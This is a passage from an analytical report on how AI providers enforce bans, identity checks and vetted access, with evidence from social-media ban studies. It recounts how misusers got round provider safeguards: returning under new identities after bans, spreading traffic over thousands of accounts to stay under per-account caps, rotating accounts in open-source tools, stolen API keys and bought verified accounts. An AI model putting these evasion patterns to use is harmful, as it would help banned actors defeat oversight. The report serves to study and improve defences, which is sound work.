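OpenAI made a similar choice about people who asked for help with biological weapons and poisons. The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of users around the world had made such requests, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). According to Pearl's summary of the findings, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), most of the requests concerned poisons, and biology and terrorism experts later judged some of ChatGPT's answers to be dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible real-world dangers.

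The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. It also says the law did not require OpenAI to report anyone.

A banned user keeps the answers they have already received. In the model's terms, a user who collects everything they need before the first ban loses no time to bans. Closing the account still prevents follow-up questions, which matter a great deal in laboratory work because a beginner's first attempts usually fail. But the user can continue with a book, a knowledgeable friend or a new account.

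The argument against over-reporting is also weaker here than it is for violent talk, because specialists could examine a few hundred cases one by one, and a single correct report could prevent many deaths. Most of these users were probably curious or writing a crime novel, and neither Pearl nor The Decoder mentions an attack that followed, which is a reason to investigate before calling the police. Even so, closing the account should not end the matter when the user has left with accurate instructions.

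### Networks that came back

The best public evidence on whether bans hold comes from providers' threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. However, each provider chooses which cases to include and can describe only the ones it noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, acknowledges that its cases are not typical. For four weapons projects, it defines "disrupted" as having banned "every account we could link to the actor", so any account Anthropic could not link would have stayed open.

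A ban can keep a determined operator away for only days. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned all associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers kept reaching Claude through business partners with zero data retention.

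The classifier was more effective than the bans. It had blocked all the exchanges connected with the original request, and it works on any account, new or old, whereas a ban works only while the provider recognises the user. When the provider can define the dangerous content precisely, blocking it may do more than pursuing the people who ask for it. But in two toxin cases described in the same report, the classifier was designed to let through most of the research, which could have produced either medicines or poisons.

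Copying a model takes far more requests than a research project, and the companies doing it use thousands of accounts. Anthropic first disclosed in February 2026 that other AI developers were training their own models on Claude's answers, on a large scale and without permission. By September it had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved the traffic to a second pool. A ban causes almost no delay for an organisation that already has replacement accounts, however long they took to create.

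Spreading requests across many accounts also defeats limits on individual accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, which would fit under a daily cap of 1,000. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, about as many as a casual user might send. A cap low enough to catch this would be too low for honest customers to tolerate. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such traffic to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

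In a case involving Russian developers of attack drones, Anthropic identified nine accounts, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If Anthropic had closed only the ninth, the group would still have had the other eight. But if a provider links accounts wrongly, perhaps because two strangers share an office or a payment card, and acts on that link, it punishes someone for another person's conduct.

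Some offenders have no account of their own to lose because they use stolen API keys. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and a criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks. To the provider, the requests seem to come from the key's owner. Banning the owner would stop the attacker temporarily, but it would also further harm a business that has just been broken into. Cancelling the key and telling the owner would stop the attacker just as quickly, so prompt notice here helps security as well as fairness.

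Even a complete ban may come too late. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but by then the group had built its own simulation tools, which work without Claude. Attack methods can also spread beyond the people who invented them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had agents carry out attacks largely on their own. By September 2026, the company had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduces much of it.

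### Account rotation as a standard feature

Evading a ban is easier when someone else has already written the software. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an API for other programs. It traced 1,588 access paths from these projects to 64 AI services. On 304 of the paths (19.1 per cent), the software could choose among several accounts or rotate them. One project can contain many paths, so the share of projects with this feature may differ.

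Most of these developers probably want free computing, and rotation lets them combine several free allowances. It also makes bans less effective, even when the operator set it up only to save money. If ten accounts share the work equally and the provider closes one, the operator loses a tenth of the capacity and can continue without interruption.

The study covers only free access, so it provides no evidence about paid accounts. The researchers also examined what the code could do, not how many people use it. Still, the projects are spreading quickly, and 93.0 per cent of them appeared in 2026. Prohibition has not discouraged their developers much. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could find, 58 explicitly forbid at least one of the practices involved.

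The ten most popular projects received 89.0 per cent of all the stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. If use is similarly concentrated, providers could affect more people with a change that stops those ten from working than with thousands of separate bans, at least until the developers adapt.

### Why a count of bans does not measure prevented harm

A provider that makes it harder for banned users to return may ban fewer accounts while preventing more harm. For example, suppose a provider closes each of an operator's accounts after one day. If the operator needs an hour to replace an account, the provider will close about 173 accounts in six months, and the operator will be active 96 per cent of the time. If a replacement takes ten days, the provider will close only about 16 accounts, and the operator will be active 9 per cent of the time.

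Totals such as Anthropic's 11.4 million account bans for the first half of 2026 also mix very different offenders. For a separate study of hacking, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to assess thoroughly, so the true number of such bans is higher. But one network of 5,000 throwaway accounts adds six times as many bans to the total as those 832 accounts.

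A ban also doesn't show what would have happened without it. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of banned accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts about data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention, so the bans can't have prevented much. One group had some material in common with a network that OpenAI had reported in October 2025. OpenAI considered this too weak to prove a connection, so it can be hard even to tell a returning offender from a new one.

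A scam network in Cambodia was probably much more harmful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and that their own messages mention victims who lost thousands of dollars each. OpenAI could not verify those sums and does not know the total. It investigated after a tip from WhatsApp, banned the accounts, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. OpenAI gave no later information about the group, so it is unclear whether those steps worked.

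Providers could publish more informative figures without revealing how they catch people. For serious misuse, they could report how many requests an offender typically completes before the ban, what share of banned operators they find again within 90 days, and how long those operators stayed away. The share found again could fall simply because a provider became worse at recognising returning users. An outside red team could help check the figures by measuring every few months how long it takes to get a working account after a ban.

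## Identity checks and access reserved for vetted users

A banned user loses very little if they can open a new account with another email address and payment card. An identity check (know-your-customer, or KYC) makes this harder by requiring an official document and usually a facial scan. The provider can then ban the person, not only the account. It can also give vetted users access to risky capabilities, such as help with writing exploits, while keeping tighter limits on everyone else.

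To enforce a ban, a provider has to recognise a face or document it has seen before. Granting access to a risky capability requires different evidence, because the provider needs to know what the applicant does for a living and for whom, which a passport doesn't show.

### What happens during a check

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists only broad triggers: access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety or compliance measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) gives more specific triggers, namely access from an unsupported country and unauthorised resale.

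The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic requires the physical document and rejects scans, digital IDs, expired cards and temporary paper documents. It may also ask for a live selfie. Software compares the selfie with the photo on the document and runs a liveness test, which checks that the camera is filming a real person and not a picture.

Persona, an outside company that OpenAI also uses, collects and stores the images for Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can look at the records on Persona's platform, for example during an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images. A user whose check fails because of a blurry photo can try again several times and then ask for help through a form.

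Anthropic can still ban a user who has passed the identity check. An earlier version of the help page, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, listed four grounds for such a ban, including "Account creation from an unsupported location". By August, Anthropic had replaced the list with a general sentence about repeated violations of its policy or terms.

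In June, an Anthropic spokesperson presented the ID check as a way to avoid bans. It would give a small group of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Used this way, a check is fairer than an immediate ban because honest users can clear up a suspicion while they still have their accounts. But it works only for suspicions that a document can settle, such as that a user is under 18.

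### Why a lasting ban requires lasting data

Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page does not specify the retention period. The earlier version of the page stated that Persona had to delete the data within limits set by Anthropic, but the August version omits that promise.

Deleting all identity data quickly would protect users' privacy, but the check would then fail to catch banned users who return. If Persona deleted everything it held on a banned user after 30 days, that person could pass with the same passport on day 31. A provider could instead keep only a scrambled code derived from the document number, which would reveal little if it leaked. But someone banned after using a passport could then return with a driving licence.

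Comparing faces would close that gap but introduce new mistakes. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, checking a selfie against a single passport photo would rarely produce a false match. But if the provider compares each newcomer with 100,000 banned faces, about one innocent newcomer in ten will match somebody on the list. A match should therefore lead to a closer look at the documents, never to an automatic ban. Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page whether it searches for banned users this way, but its privacy policy covers a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can use for such comparisons.

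### Requests that could come from either side

Attackers and defenders can ask for the same help, such as code that exploits a flaw. A provider that looks only at the request has to guess who is asking, so vetting helps by adding evidence from outside the conversation.

Suppose 10,000 users ask for such help and 100 of them are attackers. The provider could serve everyone, refuse everyone, ban the users a monitor flags, or serve only vetted users. For the table, suppose also that the monitor flags 80 per cent of the attackers and 10 per cent of the honest users, that 60 per cent of the honest users apply for vetting and pass, and that five attackers get through vetting with false or borrowed identities.

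| Policy | Attackers who get help | Honest users who get help | Honest users who lose their accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban flagged users | 20 | 8,910 | 990 |
| Serve vetted users only | 5 | 5,940 | 0 |

In this example, vetting stops more attackers than banning does, and no honest user loses an account. But it denies help to 3,960 honest users, four times as many as banning does. Vetting is therefore the better choice where a single attacker could do great damage and most honest users can manage without the capability. It would be a poor way to control ordinary coding help.

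### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. According to *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*, a help page that OpenAI updated in November, users approved for Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI keeps Astra's standard safeguards in place for Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users. Red requires a separate approval and also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, which is stronger, requires another approval.

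Before starting the identity check, an individual applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access needs a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves at each login that its holder is present. OpenAI combines an official document with other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The document connects the account to a real person, and the key then keeps other people out, which matters because a vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

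OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September 2026 to set up a key, then moved the deadline to 1 October. Members who miss it, or who later have no qualifying key on the account, lose Daybreak but keep ChatGPT and their chats. To regain access, they must pass the identity check again. Under the stricter login, a user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the whole account, and OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the protection.

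### Anthropic's programme for security professionals

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers of access.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum number of users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
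| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic requires more evidence for riskier access. For Defense Access, an applicant proves their identity and describes their security work. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access and lacks a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. It must also supply a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. An attacker who can borrow a passport in an afternoon would need at least a year to set up a convincing firm, unless they bought an existing one. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

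Safeguards still apply after approval. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things. In an approval letter from September, Anthropic (2026) told a new member that it would continue to block ransomware development, and offered a form for reporting permitted work that its filters had blocked by mistake. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. This is sensible, because an employee whose identity, job and certificates have all been verified can still turn to crime.

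Anyone who copies an agent's API key can use the vetted organisation's access without passing an identity check. Anthropic therefore makes members of the lowest tier replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys from that tier, and it recommends a system in which software obtains short-lived credentials instead.

Vetting a company doesn't vet its customers. A safety identifier can distinguish those customers, but it doesn't show whether any of them is trustworthy. Members who want to serve clients need a second approval, and so far Anthropic grants it only when clients cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

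Both companies try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it gave selected organisations its strongest model in April so that they would have time to repair flaws before attackers obtained similar models. A ban can at best take a tool away from an attacker, while trusted access also gives the tool to people who can fix the flaws the attacker would exploit.

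### Refused after passing the document check

In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company complained that OpenAI had refused them access even though Persona had confirmed their identity. Each attempt ended with a message that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible", so the researcher could not tell which was the problem. They said that Anthropic had approved them at once, and that OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team after a few tries on different devices.

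The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps because they had first applied for an organisation by mistake. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override the result or give details, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. This is only one user's report, but OpenAI stated the same policy in the August version of its help page. By November, OpenAI had softened the policy slightly to let applicants try again if the system offers another attempt, though support still cannot change or explain a decision.

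A bug is at least plausible, since OpenAI admits that a technical fault in its verification process caused it to handle some Daybreak Blue accounts wrongly. After fixing the fault, OpenAI removed these users' access. Those who wanted it back had to apply again because of OpenAI's mistake, and OpenAI did not promise to restore it.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and in October it published the factors it considers. Applicants cannot control some of these, such as whether the law where they operate could compel them to hand over their access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Better paperwork cannot resolve the legal concern for an honest security firm, but the published factors at least let the firm see why it may have been rejected.

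Providers should tell refused applicants whether they failed the identity check or have an ineligible account. Naming the exact signal behind a refusal could help criminals, but they would learn very little from this distinction, and it would save honest applicants hours.

### Companies owned from unsupported countries

Anthropic's location rules apply to companies as well as people. In September 2025, it extended them to companies controlled by owners in countries it doesn't support, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such a country.

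Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Germany. The Singaporean firm is clearly excluded. The German firm is harder to classify because the Chinese company indirectly owns only 36 per cent of it (60 per cent of 60 per cent), despite the majority stake at each step. Since Anthropic's stated concern is control, the rule probably excludes the German firm too.

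Anthropic defended its ban on China-controlled firms by arguing that governments such as China's can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also wanted to stop foreign subsidiaries from using Claude to develop rival models. The ban was the first of its kind from a major American AI company and could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

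The rule is a blunt way to reduce risk. It treats a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Germany like a supplier to the Chinese army, because Anthropic cannot easily tell which firms a government will pressure. The rule is also hard to enforce with ordinary identity checks, since an employee's passport doesn't show who owns the company. Anthropic's business check asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, which it can use to start looking for the owners.

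Users can also get around these restrictions by going through resellers. Anthropic's terms for business customers apply its location rules to those customers' users too. OpenAI planned to start screening on 20 November 2026 for outside services that offer direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

In November, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that this restriction was already in force. It covers people in unsupported countries, companies registered there, those companies' employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by owners from those countries, but it doesn't mention citizenship.

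### The Russian passports

In October 2026, Claude users with Russian passports reported that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they completed an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. One man said he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Anthropic charged him for his subscription two days before the ban and gave him no explanation. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems.

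All of this comes from the users themselves. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article on 29 October, and has made no known statement on the passport complaints since. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that there was no independent evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans.

The reports have at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's system may treat a Russian passport as a sign that its holder lives in Russia unless other evidence shows otherwise. This would fit the users' claim that bans also affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. Or Anthropic may have checked these users because it already suspected them of connecting from Russia, and the passport seemed to confirm it. Anthropic was acting against users in Russia at the time, and those users, including one who had paid $200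 a month for more than a year, had begun reporting bans on 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026).

In a letter that a user in Georgia published, Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" that broke the usage policy and said that staff had reviewed them. The letter doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't name the signals.

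Anthropic doesn't support China either, but some holders of Chinese passports passed the identity check and continued to use Claude. Another told EconoTimes that Anthropic had approved them on 31 October, checked them again on 12 November and then closed the account. This is evidence that Anthropic doesn't reject every passport from an unsupported country, but it could still be treating Russian and Chinese documents differently.

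A passport is poor evidence for enforcing a rule about where people are and whom they work for, because it shows their citizenship. An emigrant may have no accepted document from the country they live in, and a Russian in Moscow who also holds another country's passport can show that one. Anthropic could ask for a residence permit, a visa or a local bill before banning someone whose other details point to a supported country. It could also publish the share of checks that end in a ban, broken down by passport country, to show whether the complaints reflect a pattern. If Anthropic were banning people because of their nationality, discrimination law might apply.

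### When a government asks for nationality

The US government briefly restricted access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Mitchell reported that the company had no way to verify nationality in real time (*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026). About two weeks later, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported.

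Checking every direct customer would not have been enough to comply with the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such an order can also apply to a company's internal tools and autonomous agents if foreign employees can reach the model through them.

If Anthropic had known all its users' nationalities, American customers might have kept the models in June, while everyone else would have lost them. The same records would make the next such order easier to carry out. A provider that collects passports to catch criminals therefore gains the ability to cut off users by nationality, which governments may want to use for other purposes.

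### What a check costs offenders and everyone else

An identity check can delay a banned user acting alone by days or weeks instead of an hour. In the time-cost model, a delay that long deters mostly impatient offenders. Determined ones can pay someone else to pass the check and hand over the account. A hardware key doesn't prevent this, because the seller can mail the key to the buyer.

Suppose a verified account costs $50 on the black market. A network that needs 5,000 accounts would have to spend $250,000 and find 5,000 willing people, which would ruin many resellers and slow down even a large company. A hacker who needs one account would pay only $50. Identity checks are therefore much better at stopping bulk abuse than at stopping one determined person, unless the provider also vets the person's work.

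Repeated selfies would expose some sold accounts, but they would also hurt honest users. If each check wrongly failed 2 per cent of honest users, monthly checks would fail more than a fifth of them at least once in a year. Offenders also learn from one another. Chinese users have compiled a guide to avoiding Anthropic's blocks, according to BFM.ru's *Разработчику запретили пользоваться нейронкой Claude из-за того, что у него российский паспорт* (2026).

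Identity checks also burden honest users in other ways. Some have no accepted document, such as a refugee with temporary papers or someone whose only valid ID is on a phone. Others would have to give up anonymity. A person who asks a chatbot about an abusive partner or a crime at work may reasonably fear having those questions stored under an account tied to their passport. Anthropic says it uses the identity data only for verification and for safety and legal duties, but it will hand the data over when the law requires it. A leak of facial data would be worse than a leaked password because users can't change it afterward.

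Identity checks are easiest to justify for capabilities that could do serious harm and that most people never need. A provider can fairly ask a professional who wants help attacking power grids for a passport, an employer's name and proof of permission. For ordinary use, it should ask for documents only when it has a specific suspicion that the documents could resolve. It should also accept several kinds of proof and publish how long it keeps the data.

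## What bans and warnings on social media achieved

AI providers have published very little about what users do after a ban. An identity check may keep a banned user out, but it doesn't show what that person does next. Researchers know much more about people banned from social media, where posts are public and some people keep the same username when they move to another site.

Many of the studies measure toxicity with software that scores each post from 0 to 1 for how abusive it is likely to seem.

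### Reddit's ban of 2,000 communities

On 29 June 2020, Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums called subreddits, closed about 2,000 of them for promoting hate. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular of these. Members kept their accounts, so the researchers could compare what they wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban and the seven months after.

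Of the 16,540 members who had also been active elsewhere, 2,577 (15.6 per cent) posted no comments in the seven months after the ban. They had been slightly more toxic than the members who stayed. Those who stayed became 6.6 per cent less toxic on average, but for 5 per cent of users the toxicity score rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70 per cent of the typical score before the ban.

The study has no comparison group, and some people stop using Reddit in any seven months, so part of the 15.6 per cent who left may be ordinary turnover. The evidence of a backlash is also weaker than it looks. Among users whose toxicity score changed by more than 0.25, increases greatly outweighed decreases in most of the subreddits. But the typical user started at 0.137 and a score cannot fall below zero, so such a user could only enter this group by becoming more toxic.

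Studies of other bans also found mixed results, according to Cima and colleagues' review of earlier work. After Reddit closed several hateful subreddits in 2015, many members left and those who stayed used less hate speech. When Twitter banned several toxic influencers, people talked about them less and their supporters became less active and less toxic, although a few became much more toxic. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) concludes from this research that platforms should adapt their measures to the kind of user.

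### Communities that rebuilt elsewhere

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. It had banned r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", in November 2017. The study uses more than 6 million posts to compare the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

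Both communities shrank. Compared with the average before the move, daily posts fell by 55 per cent for The_Donald and 73 per cent for Incels, and fewer new people joined. Posts per member rose. The researchers matched usernames across the old and new sites and found that the people who moved had been unusually active all along, which raised the average. These people posted less after the move, by about 43 per cent for The_Donald and 31 per cent for Incels (averaged on a logarithmic scale).

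The two groups differed in how extreme they became. Among the matched members of The_Donald who wrote toxic posts both before and after the move, the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32 per cent. For Incels the rise was about 10 per cent, which could be due to chance. The_Donald's posts fell by 55 per cent, so even if the toxic share had risen by 32 per cent across the whole community, there would still have been about 40 per cent fewer toxic posts. That reduction might not outweigh the rise in toxicity if the danger comes from a few people who turn violent, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether it does.

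The_Donald had time to prepare for its ban. Reddit removed it from search results in June 2019, and its moderators responded by creating a backup site and advertising it to members. The researchers conclude that a platform planning to ban such a community should do so early, before it has many members to take along. This supports acting against an organised group without a long warning, but has little bearing on a single user who has nobody to lead elsewhere.

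A community with its own website is harder to close because its operator can keep copies of everything. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examined an attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people online and in real life. In August 2022, a member falsely reported to the police that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders. The activist then started a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected the forum against attacks that flood a server with traffic, dropped it on 3 September. Other protection firms and several large network operators followed, and the forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

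At first the publicity helped the forum. Traffic to its web addresses doubled the day after Cloudflare withdrew. When the site was down, members moved to Telegram, a messaging service, and they went back as soon as it was working. At times the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. At the end of 2022, the forum's posts and active users were still about half their earlier level, but the forum later returned to its old level, at least for a time. The campaigners had lost interest within weeks, while the operator kept finding new suppliers and eventually hosted the site through the operator's own company.

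About 87 per cent of casual users left Kiwi Farms, compared with half of the core members, the 9 per cent of users who had written 80 per cent of the posts. This fits the time-cost model's assumption that obstacles mostly stop people who were not very determined. It supports the assumption only loosely, because the casual users gave up a pastime, while the model is about people trying to finish a harmful project.

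### The sites that take in banned users

A ban can also affect people who had nothing to do with the banned group. After Reddit's bans, many people moved to Voat, a copy of Reddit with few rules. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined six of Voat's general communities, on subjects such as games, technology and funny pictures. Average toxicity there doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in 2018.

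Newcomers made up 60 to 80 per cent of active users in most periods, but usually fewer than 5 per cent of them became central figures in a community. The researchers conclude that newcomers changed the communities through their numbers rather than by becoming central figures. They suggest that a site where this happens should limit how much new accounts can post, because removing a few conspicuous offenders would miss most of the change.

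It is less certain that Reddit's bans caused the change. Tomašević and colleagues could not follow individuals from Reddit to Voat, so they counted anyone who first posted after the latest ban as a newcomer. Toxicity rose gradually, and its trend changed most sharply at different times in different communities, rather than when the bans happened. Voat's lax rules could have had the same effect without any bans, although its technology community ended up no more toxic on average than Reddit's.

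This kind of harm has no close equivalent among AI models. A banned user who moves to another provider doesn't talk to its other customers or change the answers they get, though the user could still cause that provider to tighten its filters for everyone.

### Warnings and explanations

The best evidence on warnings comes from an experiment on Twitter in the summer of 2020. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, collected the follower lists of accounts that seemed likely to be suspended for hateful language. When Twitter suspended some of these accounts, the researchers selected 4,327 of their followers who had used a hateful term in at least 3 per cent of their recent tweets. They randomly assigned these followers to receive one of six warnings or none. Each warning mentioned the suspended account and told the follower that they could be next.

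The warnings lowered the hateful share of people's tweets over the following week from an average of 7 per cent to about 6.3 per cent, a reduction of about 10 per cent. The most effective wording, which included "I understand that you have every right to express yourself", may have reduced it by 15 to 20 per cent, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). The effect had faded a month later.

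Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, their experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of bans. The warnings came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers, so official ones might work better, or they might provoke a backlash that the experiment did not find. Messages about what a user would lose seemed least effective, though the differences were small. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language instead of frightening them.

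A provider could test the same idea on users who break a minor rule. It should expect less from naming users who lost their accounts, because its customers don't follow one another and rarely notice such losses. A brief fall in rude language also doesn't show that a warning would stop someone who profits from fraud.

Explanations come after the penalty, usually when a moderator has removed a post. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used 32 million Reddit posts to examine how explanations related to users' later behaviour. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research as showing that people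 who get an explanation are less likely to break the rules again.

Explanations can also affect users other than the person whose post was removed. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha matched users of two large subreddits who had seen an explanation of why someone else's post was removed with similar users who had not. Those who had seen an explanation later posted more. AI providers explain their decisions to each user privately, so their explanations could have this wider effect only if they published examples.

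The newest large study suggests that explanations work least well for the most serious violations. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removal notices that Reddit users received from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to post far less, break the rules again, or do neither, which they call compliance. Compliance averaged 88 per cent after formatting mistakes and 77 per cent after harmful or illegal content. For harmful content, longer explanations were associated with more rule-breaking afterwards, and the researchers describe such violations as "stoppable but not easily changeable" through wording.

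People complied more often after a notice from an automated account than after one from a human moderator. Accounts that spoke for a whole moderation team had the worst effect on participation, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that they made an appeal seem hopeless. More than half of the automated notices were about things like an account being too new to post, but the difference also appeared within each type of violation. The study is observational, and everyone in it received an explanation, so it can't show what would have happened without one. Some of the people counted as complying may also have learned to hide their violations better.

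These results suggest that an automatic message might have been enough for the subscribers who unknowingly broke Google's rule on OpenClaw. An explanation is unlikely to change the mind of someone who asks for ransomware, because they already know why the provider objects. But a user whom the provider wrongly accuses of asking for ransomware still needs an explanation to respond to the accusation.

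### Losing an audience and losing a tool

A social media ban takes away an audience, which is hard to rebuild. If only half of a community moves to a new site, each post reaches at most half as many members as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think that Reddit also brought these groups new readers, because people could easily come across them there. Someone who wants malware from an AI model doesn't need an audience, and another model's answer is just as useful even if nobody else switches with them. The sharp drops at The_Donald and Incels therefore probably overstate what a model ban can achieve.

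Police action against criminal services is a closer comparison. Some websites charge a fee to flood a victim's server until it stops working. The FBI shut down groups of these services in 2018 and 2022. According to earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues, attacks fell significantly but the market recovered quickly. After the FBI closed Silk Road, an online drug market, the trade split up among several smaller ones. These operations cut off all of a supplier's customers, whereas a provider that bans one account still serves everyone else, including anyone willing to pass answers to the banned user.

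The distinction is not perfect, because a propagandist who uses a model to write posts needs an audience as well as a tool. If the model provider bans the propagandist, the followers remain on the social network, and the network is better placed to cut the propagandist off from them.

Some AI accounts are also hard to replace. A security firm may have spent weeks getting approval for trusted access, and a small business may have built its product around one model. For them, a ban is much more like losing a social media audience, while an attacker with ten throwaway accounts loses very little. Bans are therefore more likely to cause the lasting losses seen on social media for honest customers banned by mistake than for the people a provider most wants to stop.

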